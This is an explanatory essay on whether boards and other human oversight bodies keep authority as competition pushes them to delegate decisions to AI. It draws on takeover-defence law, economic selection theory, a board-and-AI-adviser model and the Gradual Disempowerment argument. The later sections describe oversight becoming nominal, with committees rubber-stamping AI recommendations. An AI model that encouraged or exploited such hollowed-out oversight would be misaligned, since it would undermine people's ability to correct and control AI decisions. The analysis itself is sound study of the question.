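# Whether human oversight bodies hold or give way under competitive pressure to delegate to AI

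## The question, and how boards defend their control

Most large organisations reserve some decisions for a small group of people, such as a company's board of directors, a foundation's trustees, or the safety committees that some technology firms have added. These groups are oversight bodies, meaning that they have formal power to approve, stop or reverse an organisation's decisions. OpenAI and Anthropic, two developers of artificial intelligence (AI), have set up bodies that can overrule investors. As AI systems improve, organisations can delegate more of these decisions to AI, which means letting an AI system make or approve a decision that a person used to make. An organisation that keeps a human decision where rivals use AI may incur an oversight penalty, which is the resulting disadvantage in speed, cost or quality. The question is whether oversight bodies protect their authority, surrender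 it, or keep it only formally as that penalty grows.

Competitive pressure on oversight bodies to delegate to AI is too new to have left a long record. The closest comparison is with hostile corporate takeovers, which American boards have resisted with mixed success since the early 1980s. Lawyers and economists have studied the defences those boards used. These defences protect a board's control of the company, but they don't prevent the board from delegating all its decisions to an AI system or customers from leaving.

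### A company that keeps its human approvals

Northgate, an invented freight company, has nine directors and 100 shares that trade at $10 each. Its board requires people to approve every major decision, such as signing a large contract or closing a depot. A committee of directors meets twice a week, so a customer can wait four days for a price on a year's shipping. Northgate's rival, Southline, lets an AI system set the price and sign the contract within minutes. For now, we assume that Southline's decisions are about as good as Northgate's.

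Customers put the first pressure on the board, because shippers who want a quick answer go to Southline. No director loses a seat over this, and for a while each loss may look like an ordinary lost bid.

Investors can act on the board directly. Shareholders who think Northgate would earn more with Southline's methods can elect other directors, or a bidder can buy the company and appoint its own. The third pressure comes from the people and firms Northgate depends on. Its best analysts may prefer an employer that lets their software act, and a port operator whose own systems negotiate automatically may refuse to hold a berth for four days while Northgate waits for a committee to meet.

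These pressures reinforce one another. If lost contracts push the shares from $10 down to $7, a bidder who believes an automated Northgate would be worth $10 a share can offer $8.50. Shareholders would get 21% more than the market price, and the bidder would still expect a profit. A takeover defence can block that bid, but it does not bring back the lost contracts.

Northgate's story can then end in four ways:

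- The board keeps its authority and the company survives. Perhaps some customers will pay for a human signature, or Southline's system makes expensive mistakes, or the law imposes the same delay on both firms.
- The board keeps its authority and the company shrinks, or a buyer picks up what remains. Human approval then covers a smaller and smaller part of the freight market.
- The board gives up its authority openly, by voting to let an AI system price and sign contracts. This is capitulation, the surrender of a power or a rule under outside pressure.
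- The board keeps its formal authority while real authority passes to AI. The committee still meets and still signs, but it signs whatever the system recommends.

When a board openly gives up control, there is at least a dated resolution that a later board can repeal. A committee that has gradually come to sign everything may not know that anything has changed.

### Formal and real authority

The distinction behind that last outcome comes from the economics of human hierarchies. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) defines formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. In the paper's model, a superior can always overrule a subordinate's proposal, but she does so only when she has learned enough to know that another project would suit her better. Otherwise she approves the proposal, because choosing blindly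 could turn out worse. Rubber-stamping is therefore a sensible policy for a badly informed superior in this model, and it gives the subordinate real authority without formal authority.

In the model, the superior learns what the options are worth with probability *E*, and the subordinate does with probability *e*. The subordinate's choice prevails with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*. Suppose that Northgate's committee studies three in ten proposals closely enough to form its own view, and that the AI system always has a recommendation. The system then controls 70% of the decisions. If the number of proposals triples while the committee's hours stay the same, the committee can study only one in ten, and the system's share rises to 90% without any change in the rules.

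Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates. They observe that company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have little choice but to approve it. The subordinate they describe is a person with a career and private interests, which an AI system may lack. But the superior rubber-stamps decisions because she knows less than the subordinate, and that gap can be just as wide when the subordinate is an AI system.

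Telling real authority from formal authority in practice is harder. One measure Aghion and Tirole suggest is how often superiors overrule subordinates, but they warn that subordinates may hold back proposals they expect to fail. A low count can also reflect deliberate restraint, since a superior who could judge every proposal may save her interventions for the important ones. An approval rate of 99% at Northgate would therefore not show whether the directors had real authority. That depends on whether they could have recognised a bad recommendation if they had received one.

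### How outsiders replace a board

A board hires and dismisses the chief executive and approves the company's strategy and largest transactions. Aghion and Tirole describe directors as having wide powers, while shareholders, who own the company, keep formal authority over only a few matters, chiefly mergers, changes to the corporate charter and the election of directors. An outsider who wants Northgate to automate must therefore persuade its directors or replace them. An attempt to gain control of a company against its board's wishes is called a hostile takeover, and the general trade in the power to run companies is called the market for corporate control.

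In a tender offer, the bidder bypasses the directors and publicly offers to buy shares from all shareholders at a stated price, normally above the market price. Each shareholder decides whether to sell. In the 1960s bidders set very short deadlines to rush shareholders into selling, and Congress responded with the Williams Act of 1968 (Karpoff and Wittry, 2022, *Corporate Takeover Defenses*). Rules under the act came to require investors to disclose stakes of 5% or more and bidders to keep offers open for at least 20 business days. In April 2026 staff at the SEC, the American market regulator, cut the minimum to 10 business days for certain all-cash offers (SEC, 2026). An outside bidder qualifies only if it has a negotiated merger agreement, so a hostile bidder must still keep its offer open for at least 20 business days.

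In a proxy contest, a challenger nominates rival candidates for the board and asks shareholders for their proxies. A proxy is a form that authorises somebody else to vote for the shareholder, and most shareholders sign one instead of attending the annual meeting. A challenger with a small stake can therefore win if enough other shareholders agree. John D. Rockefeller Jr. used this method in 1929 to oust the chairman of Standard Oil of Indiana.

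If the board had no defences, either instrument would work. A bidder who bought 51 of Northgate's 100 shares could elect a new board at the next annual meeting, and that board could adopt Southline's methods the same day.

### The poison pill

The poison pill, which first appeared in 1982, makes it ruinously expensive for a bidder to buy a majority of the shares. Once the bidder's stake passes a set level, all other shareholders may buy new shares at a discount. Bebchuk, Coates and Subramanian (2002), in *The Powerful Antitakeover Force of Staggered Boards*, put the usual level at 10 or 15%. They distinguish "flip-in" plans, which offer discounted shares in the target company, from "flip-over" plans, which offer discounted shares in the acquirer.

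Suppose a bidder holds 15 of Northgate's 100 shares and triggers a flip-in pill. Each of the other 85 shares now carries the right to buy one new share for $5, half the market price. If all the other holders use that right, Northgate issues 85 new shares and raises $425.

| | Before the pill | After the pill |
|---|---|---|
| Shares in existence | 100 | 185 |
| Value of the company | $1,000 | $1,425 |
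| Value of one share | $10.00 | $7.70 |
| Bidder's stake | 15% | 8.1% |
| Value of bidder's 15 shares | $150.00 | $115.54 |

The bidder has lost about 23% of its investment and nearly half its voting power. Its loss of $34.46 goes to the other shareholders, who paid $425 to increase their holdings from 85 shares worth $850 to 170 shares worth $1,309.46. To reach a majority, the bidder now needs 78 more shares, at a cost of about $601, compared with 36 shares and $360 before the pill, at market prices. A harsher plan that let each holder buy three new shares would cut the bidder's stake to 4.2% and the value of its shares by 36%.

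A poison pill works by deterring bidders. Bebchuk and colleagues found that in the pill's first fifteen or so years, no bidder had deliberately accepted the dilution and kept buying. Twitter's board adopted a pill against Elon Musk in April 2022. Fortune (2022) reported that it would be triggered by a 15% stake and expire after a year. Other shareholders could then have bought stock at half price, according to the Corporate Finance Institute. Ten days later the board agreed to sell to Musk, so adopting a pill does not commit a board to resist.

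The pill cannot commit the board because directors can cancel, or "redeem", it whenever they choose. They need that freedom to accept a bid they like, but it also lets a bidder who wins a majority of the board have the pill redeemed and then buy the shares. Some boards tried to prevent this with "dead hand" pills, which only the directors already in office (or successors they approved) could redeem. Courts in New York and Delaware struck down devices of this sort, although Pennsylvania, Maryland and Georgia have allowed some of them.

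Delaware's rules on how long a board may keep a pill in place matter most, because so many large American companies are incorporated there. Its Supreme Court upheld the pill in 1985, in *Moran v. Household International*, but cautioned that directors could not reject offers arbitrarily. In 1988 a lower-court judge applied that limit and ordered a company called Interco to redeem its pill. The Supreme Court rejected his approach a year later, and Bebchuk and colleagues found no case between then and 2002 in which a Delaware court had ordered a redemption. The judges' justification was that shareholders who disliked a board's refusal could vote the directors out. How long a board can hold out therefore depends on how quickly shareholders can replace it.

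In Karpoff and Wittry's data on large American companies, the share with a poison pill in force fell from 56% in 2000 to under 2% in 2021. This is weak evidence that boards have given up the defense, because a board can adopt a pill at any time without a shareholder vote. Scholars call this ability the shadow pill, and Karpoff and Wittry report wide agreement that virtually every American public company has it.

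### Staggered boards and the second election

Under American law, every director stands for election every year by default. A bidder could then replace all nine of Northgate's directors at one meeting, redeem the pill and complete its tender offer. A staggered board, also called a classified board, prevents this. The company divides its directors into classes, usually three, and shareholders elect one class each year for a three-year term.

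With nine directors in three classes, only three seats are up for election at each annual meeting. A bidder that wins all three is still two seats short of a majority and must win more at the next meeting, a year later. Gaining control therefore takes a full year if the bidder appears just before an annual meeting, and nearly two if it appears just after one.

Staggering alone was a rather weak defence. Before the pill existed, a bidder could buy a majority of the shares and then wait, and most observers expected the old directors to resign once they faced an owner they could not outvote. With the pill, the bidder must win the elections before it can buy. Besides causing delay, the second election forces the bidder to choose between keeping its price open for a year, at the risk of a falling market, and asking shareholders to vote without a firm offer. Bebchuk and colleagues argue that combining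 a staggered board with a pill protects incumbents better than guaranteed three-year terms for the whole board would.

Air Products, an industrial gas company, tested each of these defenses when it tried to buy its competitor Airgas. It opened a tender offer at $60 a share in February 2010 and had raised it to $65.50 by September. Airgas had nine directors in three classes, and at the annual meeting on 15 September its shareholders elected all three Air Products nominees. Peter McCausland, Airgas's chief executive, lost his seat. Eight days later the board created a tenth seat and appointed him to it.

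Air Products now needed a second election, or a way around one. Under Airgas's charter, removing directors mid-term without cause required 67% of the voting power, as did a shareholder vote to rewrite the bylaws on the board's size and terms. To get a second election sooner, Air Products also proposed a bylaw at the September meeting that would move the next annual meeting up to January 2011, only four months away. The proposal won 51.8% of the votes cast, or 45.8% of the votes that shareholders could have cast. In *Airgas, Inc. v. Air Products and Chemicals, Inc*, Ridgely (2010), writing for the Delaware Supreme Court, held the bylaw invalid because it cut eight months from the sitting directors' three-year terms, a change that also required 67%.

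The bidder then raised its offer to $70, which Morgan Lewis' *The End of Shotgun Weddings in Delaware* (2011) puts at 61% above Airgas's share price before the first offer. The three new directors, who had campaigned on taking a fresh look at the bid, did so and joined the rest of the board in rejecting it, according to the law firm Gibson Dunn. In February 2011 a Delaware trial judge, Chancellor Chandler, allowed the board to keep its poison pill. In the written opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, he accepted that the low price was a legitimate threat and counted the likelihood that most shareholders would take it as part of the reason to let the board block them.

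Large companies have been giving up staggered boards. In Karpoff and Wittry's data, 58% of them had one in 2000 and 28% did in 2021. Staggered boards have become more common at smaller companies. At a company that elects its whole board every year, a poison pill holds off a determined bidder only until the bidder wins a board election.

### Dual-class shares

A dual-class structure gives some shares far more votes than others, which can make it impossible for a bidder to win a board election. Suppose Northgate's founder holds 20 of the 100 shares, with ten votes each, and the other 80 shares carry one vote each. The founder then has 200 of 280 votes, or 71%, with a fifth of the capital. A bidder who bought every other share would have 29% of the votes and could not elect a single director against the founder's wishes. Managers were already reorganising companies this way in the early twentieth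 century to prevent proxy contests.

High-vote shares protect the board only as long as the person who holds them agrees with it. If Northgate's founder wants to keep human approval, no investor can force the directors to drop it. But a founder who comes to prefer Southline's methods can use the same 71% of the votes to elect directors who will adopt them, and neither a poison pill nor the other shareholders' votes will keep the old board in place.

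## What economic theory predicts about control under competition

A founder with 71% of the votes in Northgate can block any takeover, but she cannot stop shippers from taking their business to its rival, Southline. Economists have mostly modelled takeover pressure and competition for customers separately. Takeover theories explain when outsiders will want to replace a board. Market selection theories deal with companies that earn less than their rivals, including those that nobody can take over.

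### Takeover threat as discipline

Until the 1960s, economists and lawyers judged mergers mainly by whether they reduced competition. In 1965 the American legal scholar Henry Manne argued that many mergers happen because somebody expects to run a company better than its present managers do. *Manne, Mergers, and the Market for Corporate Control* (McChesney, 1999) quotes the central passages of his article. Manne treated control of a company as a valuable asset in itself. Bad management pushes the share price below what the shares would be worth under better managers, so a bidder can profit by buying control and improving the company. Manne thought small shareholders probably gain the most, because they have no practical way to supervise managers themselves.

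The argument depends on share prices closely following the quality of management, which Manne called a fundamental premise. If they do, Northgate's board cannot safely keep human approvals that cost far more than they are worth. McChesney points out that Manne never specified how new managers would raise a company's value, so the theory fits a bidder who automates decisions as well as one who sacks a lazy executive. Conversely, if Southline's AI system signs bad contracts and its shares fall, a bidder can profit by buying the company and putting people back in charge.

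Even on these assumptions, the threat of takeover disciplines a board only loosely, because a bidder has to pay more than the market price. Suppose Northgate would be worth $10 a share with Southline's methods, and its shareholders will only sell for 30% more than the current share price. A bid makes money only if the shares trade below $7.69. The board could therefore sacrifice up to 23% of the company's potential value before anyone had a reason to bid, and more if it had a poison pill. *Why Do Corporations Merge and Why Should Law Care?*, a review of the research on mergers, goes further and concludes that the market in hostile takeovers brings no meaningful benefits.

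### Takeover threat as a cause of short-sighted choices

Manne assumes that shareholders can tell a well-run company from a badly run one. *Takeover Threats and Managerial Myopia* (Stein, 1988) examines what happens when they can't. Temporarily low earnings may then push the shares below their true value and attract a bidder who buys the company at that price. To avoid this, managers keep current profits up at the expense of the company's long-term interests.

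Suppose that Northgate's human approvals cut this year's profit by $100 but will later bring in contracts worth $200 from shippers who have learned to trust its quotes. The company was worth $1,000, or $10 a share, and is now worth $1,100, or $11 a share. Shareholders see only the lower profit, so the share price falls to $9. A bidder who knows about the future contracts offers $10, and the shareholders accept, losing $1 a share relative to what the company is worth. A board that expects this can keep the share price at $10 by dropping the approvals now, but the company then forgoes the $100 gain.

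In Stein's model, how bad this gets depends on what shareholders believe, how much inside information bidders have, and how much managers care about keeping control. Trustees with no salary or shares at stake might therefore resist the pressure better than executives.

Better-informed investors would not necessarily solve the problem. In a second model, from *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989), managers give up good investments to inflate current earnings even though investors fully expect them to. Investors mark down reported profits to correct for the inflation, so a company that refuses to inflate its earnings looks worse than it is. If investors assumed that every freight company had already dropped its slow human checks, they would blame Northgate's lower profit on bad management.

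Investors are especially likely to misjudge human approval in this way. They can see contracts lost to delay in the next set of accounts, but they mostly can't see the disastrous contracts that a committee stopped. Manne's theory is therefore more convincing about the cost of delay, and Stein's about the value of careful judgement.

### Survival without intention

Neither theory of takeover applies to a company that no outsider can buy. Such a company still has to compete for customers, workers and capital, and according to Econlib, an online economics library, these markets discipline every firm.

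Alchian (1950), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, argued that economists could predict which kinds of company would survive without knowing what their managers wanted. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads picked at random, when only one road has petrol stations. Soon the only travellers still moving are on that road, and an observer might credit them with foresight. Similarly, companies that make profits survive and companies that make losses disappear, whatever their managers intended.

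In one of Alchian's examples, wages rise and every business owner tells a researcher that the workforce will stay the same size. Companies that happen to employ fewer workers per machine now have lower costs, so more of them survive. The average company ends up with fewer workers per machine, although no owner changed anything. The example applies almost directly to human approvals and AI. Every existing freight company's board could keep a promise never to delegate, and the industry could still end up controlled by AI because newcomers who had made no such promise took the customers.

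A firm's survival depends on its profit relative to its actual competitors. Alchian compared this to a race, which the fastest runner wins even if all the runners are loafing. Northgate loses few customers over a four-day wait while every freight company imposes one, but the wait becomes a problem when the first rival drops it. A rule that binds the whole industry can therefore preserve human decisions that no single board could preserve alone.

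Alchian also gave luck a large role. In an example he borrowed from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, and each pair stops when the two players are level again. If they tossed once a second for eight hours a day, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years. A long winning record can be pure chance, but managers copy successful rivals anyway, partly because copying spares them a decision of their own that would look inexcusable if it went wrong. Suppose Southline's system has a one-in-ten chance each year of making a ruinous mistake. It has a 59% chance of avoiding one for five years, and by then other boards may have installed the same system.

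Milton Friedman made a stronger claim in 1953, that natural selection among companies supports the assumption that they maximise profits. Sidney Winter replied in 1964 by trying to identify when selection could do this, and Hodgson (1994) later extended Winter's critique in *Optimisation and Evolution*. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes the model that Winter later built with Richard Nelson. In this model, companies pay for expansion out of the profits they don't hand to their owners, so the most profitable company grows fastest and eventually dominates. To get this result, Nelson and Winter had to assume that prices stay fixed and that all companies have access to the same technology. They warned that the most profitable way of making decisions might change with market conditions.

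A later model, published by Blume and Easley in 2002, supports the warning. In it, prices respond as companies grow, and efficient companies can lose out to inefficient ones. A milder version of this effect might help Northgate. If automated quotes became cheap and common, some shippers might pay extra for careful ones, and Northgate's disadvantage would shrink as the company got smaller.

Maximising profit can also make a company less likely to survive. Blume and Easley summarise a 1999 model by Dutta and Radner in which a company that maximises the expected value of its dividends keeps only limited reserves, so a long enough run of losses bankrupts it. A company that gives up some expected profit for safety may outlast it, and requiring human approval could be one way to do that.

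Schaffer showed in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?* that a company with market power may give up some of its own profit because doing so harms its competitors more. A large automated freight company could therefore sell below cost until Northgate closed, even if its decisions were no better than Northgate's.

### How quickly a slower company loses ground

How fast Northgate loses share to Southline depends heavily on the size of its disadvantage. The two start out equally large, but Northgate grows at a rate *g* and Southline at *g* + *d*. After *t* years, Southline is e^(*dt*) times as large as Northgate, where e is about 2.718, so Northgate's share of their combined business is 1/(1 + e^(*dt*)).

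| Growth gap *d* | Northgate's share after 5 years | Share after 10 years | Years until share falls to 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 47.5% | 45.0% | 110 |
| 0.10 | 37.8% | 26.9% | 22 |
| 0.50 | 7.6% | 0.7% | 4.4 |

In a model like Nelson and Winter's, the gap *d* comes from profits. If both companies reinvest everything they earn, and Northgate makes 8% a year on its capital while Southline makes 10%, the gap is 0.02. A board could tolerate that for longer than any of its directors will serve. A gap of 0.5 would nearly eliminate Northgate within a decade, but it is hard to see how a freight company could grow that much faster than its rival on retained earnings alone. It would need outside investors or a very fast-growing market.

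The formula does not depend on Northgate's own growth rate, so its share can fall even while the company grows. At 3% growth and a gap of 0.02, Northgate is 16% larger after five years. Its directors make more decisions than before, but people make a smaller proportion of all decisions in the market.

The formula assumes that the gap stays constant and that neither company copies the other. The second assumption seems the more serious problem. Northgate's directors would probably notice the decline shown in the table's middle row long before their share reached 10%, and could close the gap by delegating. Slow selection gives a board time to resist, but the board may also change its mind during that time.

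### Why a fixed human step grows costlier

The gap may also widen as AI improves. Suppose a freight contract takes 100 hours from first enquiry to signature, of which people spend 20 approving it. AI then speeds up the other 80 hours of work tenfold, to 8 hours. The total falls to 28 hours, and approval now takes up 71% of it instead of 20%, although people work as fast as before. Computer engineers know this pattern as Amdahl's law.

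A board considering dropping human approval will care more about how much time this would save. Assume an AI system can approve a contract almost instantly. Before the speed-up, removing human approval would have cut the cycle from 100 hours to 80, making Northgate 1.25 times as fast. Afterwards, it would cut the cycle from 28 hours to 8, making the company 3.5 times as fast. If AI sped up the other work a hundredfold, removing human approval would make the company 26 times as fast. The temptation to automate approval therefore grows as the other work gets faster.

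Hiring more reviewers would let Northgate handle more contracts at once, but each shipper would still wait 20 hours for approval. Reviewing only one contract in five would cut the average cycle to 12 hours, but AI would decide the other four. Whether the delay loses Northgate business depends on the customer, since a shipper whose cargo leaves next month may not care if the quote takes 28 hours or 8.

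Ferreira and Li (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Boardroom*, cite Lamba's argument that verification, the checking of answers, is likely to become the main bottleneck in the age of AI. Their own model is instead about whether the board hears about a decision at all.

### A chief executive with a private AI adviser

Boards advise chief executives and also decide whether to dismiss them. The two jobs conflict, because a chief executive who asks for help reveals that she needs it. Ferreira and Li's model of this conflict runs as follows:

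1. Shareholders choose how independent the board will be, and the chief executive gets a bonus for a successful deal.
2. The chief executive works to find a possible deal, assesses it, and checks whether her assessment is right. Without AI, she gets half of them right.
3. If she got it wrong, she can ask the board, which gives good advice but then knows that she failed. She can also ask an AI system in private.
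4. A board that is free to dismiss her will do so if she asked for help, because an average replacement would probably be better.

Let *b* be the probability that the board solves her problem, *a* the probability that the AI system does, *w* her bonus, and *B* the value she places on keeping her job. If she asks the board, her chance of a bonus rises from *a* to *b*, but she risks losing *B*. In this simplified notation, she will ask only if the probability that the board is free to dismiss her is no higher than

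(*b* − *a*) × *w* / *B*.

Shareholders want the chief executive to consult the board, because it gives the better advice. So they choose a board friendly enough to keep her talking, even though it will sometimes retain a chief executive it should replace.

With the values used in the paper's charts (*b* = 0.6, *w* = 0.04, *B* = 0.048), the limit is 50% without AI. An AI system that solves a fifth of the problems that defeat the chief executive lowers it to 33%. Her job is then safer, so shareholders can motivate her with a smaller bonus of about 0.033. This gives her less reason to seek help, and the limit falls further, to 28%.

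The chief executive in this model still takes her problems to the board. Ferreira and Li stress that the damage comes from the AI system's availability, whether or not she uses it. The company is worth less because it keeps more weak chief executives. The chief executive is no better off because her lower pay cancels out her greater job security. If AI instead makes her better at assessing deals herself, the company gains value. But her pay still falls, and her incentive to consult the board falls with it, so shareholders again choose a less independent board.

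All of this assumes that the board gives better advice than the AI system does. Once the system's advice is as good, even a chief executive with no competitors has no reason to bring the board her problems, and the directors lose their main way of learning about them. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the board would keep its formal authority but lose the real authority that depended on this information.

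Giving the board its own AI may not be enough to keep it independent. Suppose the chief executive's system solves 10% of her hard problems, and the board's system raises the board's success rate from 60% to 70%. The board is still 60 percentage points ahead of her system, but the limit falls from 50% to 45% because her bonus has shrunk. To keep its independence, the board would have to gain considerably more from AI than the chief executive does. In an article for ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Ferreira calls that unlikely because chief executives use AI every day and most independent directors work part-time.

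AI could also help directors find out about deals without the chief executive telling them. This makes no difference in the model, because shareholders have already chosen terms under which the chief executive prefers to tell the directors.

The prediction depends on two assumptions. The first is that shareholders cannot offer unlimited severance pay. In the model, unlimited severance could compensate a chief executive for the risk of asking for help and so allow a fully independent board. This assumption is realistic for the United States, where tax rules penalise very large severance payments. The second is that the chief executive's use of AI is private. If the board could read her exchanges with the system, it would presumably learn as much from them as from a request for help, and she would gain less by avoiding the directors.

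Ferreira and Li do not test the model on real boards, but they cite experiments by Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in which people with access to an AI answer largely stopped saying "I don't know". They answered far more questions, got them right less often and became more confident. A chief executive who reacted this way would bring fewer problems to her board even if she did not fear dismissal.

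### Competition and human disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the argument about competition from companies to whole societies. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because they cannot run without people. Consumer spending accounts for about 70% of American output, and about 60% of output goes to pay for labour, so companies need people both as customers and as workers. People also steer these systems deliberately, for instance by voting, striking or boycotting. If AI replaced human labour and judgement, both kinds of influence would weaken.

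Companies would drive much of this change because they compete. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI systems eventually to make better and faster decisions about matters such as investment and supply chains, so companies with strict human oversight would probably fall well behind, perhaps until they could no longer compete. Costs also favor AI. A company can copy an AI system for the price of the computing power, while a human expert needs years of training, and employers must pay taxes and provide safety protections for people but not for software.

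They add that people and firms will stop investing in skills they expect AI to take over. If nobody trains as a freight analyst any more, Northgate's committee will eventually have no members who can recognise a bad contract, and its approvals will be worthless even if no customer ever objects to the wait.

Governments could step in to protect human decision-making, but Kulveit and colleagues doubt they would do so reliably. Companies that profit from AI can spend those profits to influence policy and public opinion. A state that gets its tax revenue from AI profits also needs its citizens less.

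The paper argues from incentives and does not estimate how large the competitive disadvantage would be. It predicts that decision-makers who give in to the pressure will "eventually" displace those who resist, which could take five years or more than a century according to the growth-gap calculation. Winter's criticism also applies, because the prediction requires delegation to stay more profitable as prices and customers adjust to it.

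Raymond Douglas, the paper's second author, thinks some readers overemphasize competition. In a follow-up post, also titled *Gradual Disempowerment* (Raymond D, 2025), he argues that societies already contain patterns that seek influence and can keep expanding even without competitors. Technology can also lead people to harm themselves without giving anyone a competitive advantage, as certain drugs do. He worries that people who see only competition will think controlling it would solve everything. Ferreira and Li's model is one case they would miss, because its boards become less independent even though the company has no rivals.

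Douglas also lists the counterarguments that readers raised most prominently:

- People could keep pace with AI by investing in it, much as the owner of an index fund keeps pace with the stock market.
- AI systems that reliably do what people want could help to solve the problem.
- Humanity will have every incentive to solve it anyway, so it needs no special effort now.
- The technology may favour defence over attack, or citizens over oppressive governments.
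- Total wealth may grow faster than the human share of it falls.
- More democracy, and possibly less or better capitalism, may be most of what is needed.

The points about investment and total wealth concern what people own, so oversight bodies could lose their authority even if those points are right. A Northgate shareholder who also holds Southline shares may get richer as Northgate shrinks, but fewer people will be approving freight contracts. Douglas is not confident about the wealth either, because he expects that property rights will not protect human influence by default. The point about reliable AI is harder to dismiss, because a board that could trust an AI system to check other AI systems might keep more real authority than a board without that help, provided that its directors could tell whether the checking was done well.

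### Reasons why delegation may not pay

Competition pushes companies to delegate only if delegation is profitable, and the most obvious reason it might not be is that AI systems make mistakes. Suppose human approval costs Northgate $20 a year in lost contracts. Without approval, an AI system has a one-in-ten chance each year of signing a contract that loses $300. A committee that catches every such contract saves $30 a year on average and is worth keeping, but one that catches only half saves $15 and is not. If the chance of a bad contract falls to one in twenty, even a perfect committee saves only $15. This case for human approval therefore weakens as AI systems get more accurate, while faster machines raise the cost of waiting for approval.

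Reviewers also introduce mistakes when they overrule a correct recommendation. Ferreira and Li summarise a model by Zhong (2025) in which the best division of authority depends on how many errors the final decision-maker corrects and how many it adds. In Zhong's model, AI typically does best as the final decision-maker, whereas in most oversight bodies humans make the final decision. Huang and Ouyang (2025), whom Ferreira and Li also cite, assume that AI advisers are free of human bias but struggle with information that is hard to put into words. On that assumption, Northgate's directors might keep an advantage on a contract that depends on whether a certain port manager keeps his promises.

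People and AI may also do better together than people alone. In an experiment that Ferreira and Li cite, Dell'Acqua and colleagues studied 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. Those who used GPT-4, a model far weaker than today's best, completed 12.2% more tasks than the others, worked 25.1% faster and produced work of over 40% higher quality. This is a good reason to give Northgate's committee an AI assistant, but it is little evidence on whether the committee should have the last word, because the experiment did not test AI working alone. The committee would also still be the bottleneck. If it took 15 hours instead of 20, the cycle would shorten from 28 hours to 23, and the committee would still account for 65% of it.

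Liability can make delegation less attractive, but only if the company that delegates pays for the harm. If courts made Southline compensate everyone hurt by a bad contract, a mistake that would otherwise cost it $300 might cost it $600, and human review would look cheap by comparison. If the losses fall on outsiders, or exceed what Southline can pay before going bankrupt, it keeps the savings from delegation while other people bear part of the cost.

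Customers could protect human approval more directly by paying for it. Some shippers with valuable cargo may pay extra for a contract that a named person has examined, and if the extra covers the $20, Northgate has no oversight penalty in that part of the market. This protection lasts only while shippers can tell whether the person examined the contract or just signed it. If they can't, a company whose committee signs whatever its system recommends can charge the same premium without paying for the examination, and by Alchian's reasoning it is more likely to survive than one whose committee reads the contracts.

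## Whether takeover defences keep boards in control, and when boards give them up

A company that is losing customers to a faster rival may have years to respond, but a hostile bidder can end a board's control within months unless the board's defences work. To test those defences, some researchers counted how many companies stayed independent after a hostile bid, and others compared companies with and without defences to see which attracted bids.

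### Boards that faced a hostile bid

Bebchuk and colleagues collected all 92 hostile bids for American companies that began and ended between January 1996 and December 2000. Fifty-six of the targets had staggered boards. Bidders could bypass eleven of these, for instance because shareholders could dismiss directors mid-term, and the researchers classed the other 45 as effective. All 92 targets had a poison pill or adopted one after the bid arrived, but their boards differed in how quickly a bidder could vote them out.

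| Outcome | Effective staggered board (45 targets) | No effective staggered board (47 targets) |
|---|---|---|
| Independent after 9 months | 60% | 34% |
| Sold to the first bidder within 9 months | 16% | 32% |
| Sold to another buyer within 9 months | 24% | 34% |
| Independent after 30 months | 47% | 23% |
| Sold to the first bidder within 30 months | 16% | 34% |
| Sold to another buyer within 30 months | 38% | 44% |

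Bebchuk and colleagues estimated that an effective staggered board raised the average target's chance of staying independent for nine months from 34% to 61%, after allowing for the size of the deal, the premium and the bidder's tactics. The estimate is rough because the sample was only 92 bids. A simple calculation from the nine-month figures gives a 95% confidence interval for the gap of about 6 to 46 percentage points.

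Having a poison pill before the bid made no measurable difference to the outcome, which makes sense if any board can adopt one after a bid arrives. Dual-class shares also made no measurable difference. Bebchuk and colleagues suspect this is because many insiders had sold enough of their high-vote shares to lose control of the outcome.

No bidder in the sample won the two elections it needed to take over an effective staggered board. Only one contest reached a first vote, in which U.S. Surgical won two seats on the board of Circon, a medical device maker. One of Circon's existing directors had advised the chief executive to "wait it out" because something was bound to happen, and U.S. Surgical did eventually give up. Although the board beat the bid, Circon's sales stayed flat for the 26 months it lasted, and the chief executive said that no amount of money was enough to keep the sales force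 in place.

Within thirty months, 24 of the 45 companies with effective staggered boards had a new owner. Their boards had agreed to a sale, and no bidder had won control through a shareholder vote. Bebchuk and colleagues mention possible reasons, including pressure from large shareholders and the money that directors and executives stood to make from stock options and golden parachutes (payments to executives who lose their jobs in a takeover). Some boards had also already agreed to sell to another buyer, which under Delaware law can oblige them to take the best price on offer.

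Companies that chose staggered boards might have been more determined to stay independent anyway. Bebchuk and colleagues reply that shareholders almost stopped approving new staggered boards after 1990, so most of these companies had made the choice in the 1980s or earlier, long before the bids. This weakens the objection but doesn't remove it, because a company that valued its independence in 1985 may still have valued it in 1997.

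### Whether defences keep bidders away

In a companion study, Bebchuk and colleagues were surprised to find no evidence that bidders avoided companies with effective staggered boards, even though these boards are so hard to beat. One explanation they offer is that bidders' lawyers had not yet understood how strong the defence was.

Bates, Becher and Lemmon (2008), in *Board classification and managerial entrenchment*, reached the opposite conclusion on both points. Between 1990 and 2002, companies with staggered boards received slightly fewer bids, but those that received one were as likely as other companies to be acquired. John, Kadyrzhanova and Lee (2024), in *Do Classified Boards Deter Takeovers?*, put the first effect at 0.6 percentage points. In their own sample, 6.6% of companies receive a bid in an average year. Cutting that to 6.0% would lower a company's chance of receiving at least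 one bid in ten years from about 50% to 46%.

The studies may disagree partly because they compared different things. Bates and colleagues compared targets with staggered boards to targets without them, whereas Bebchuk and colleagues found a significant effect only for staggered boards that a bidder could not bypass.

More generally, companies that expect a bid have more reason to adopt defences, which distorts every comparison of this kind. Suppose that without a defence 20% of attractive companies and 10% of unattractive ones would receive a bid, and that a defence halves the risk. If every attractive company adopts the defence and no unattractive one does, 10% of each group will receive a bid, and a researcher comparing the groups will conclude that the defence does nothing.

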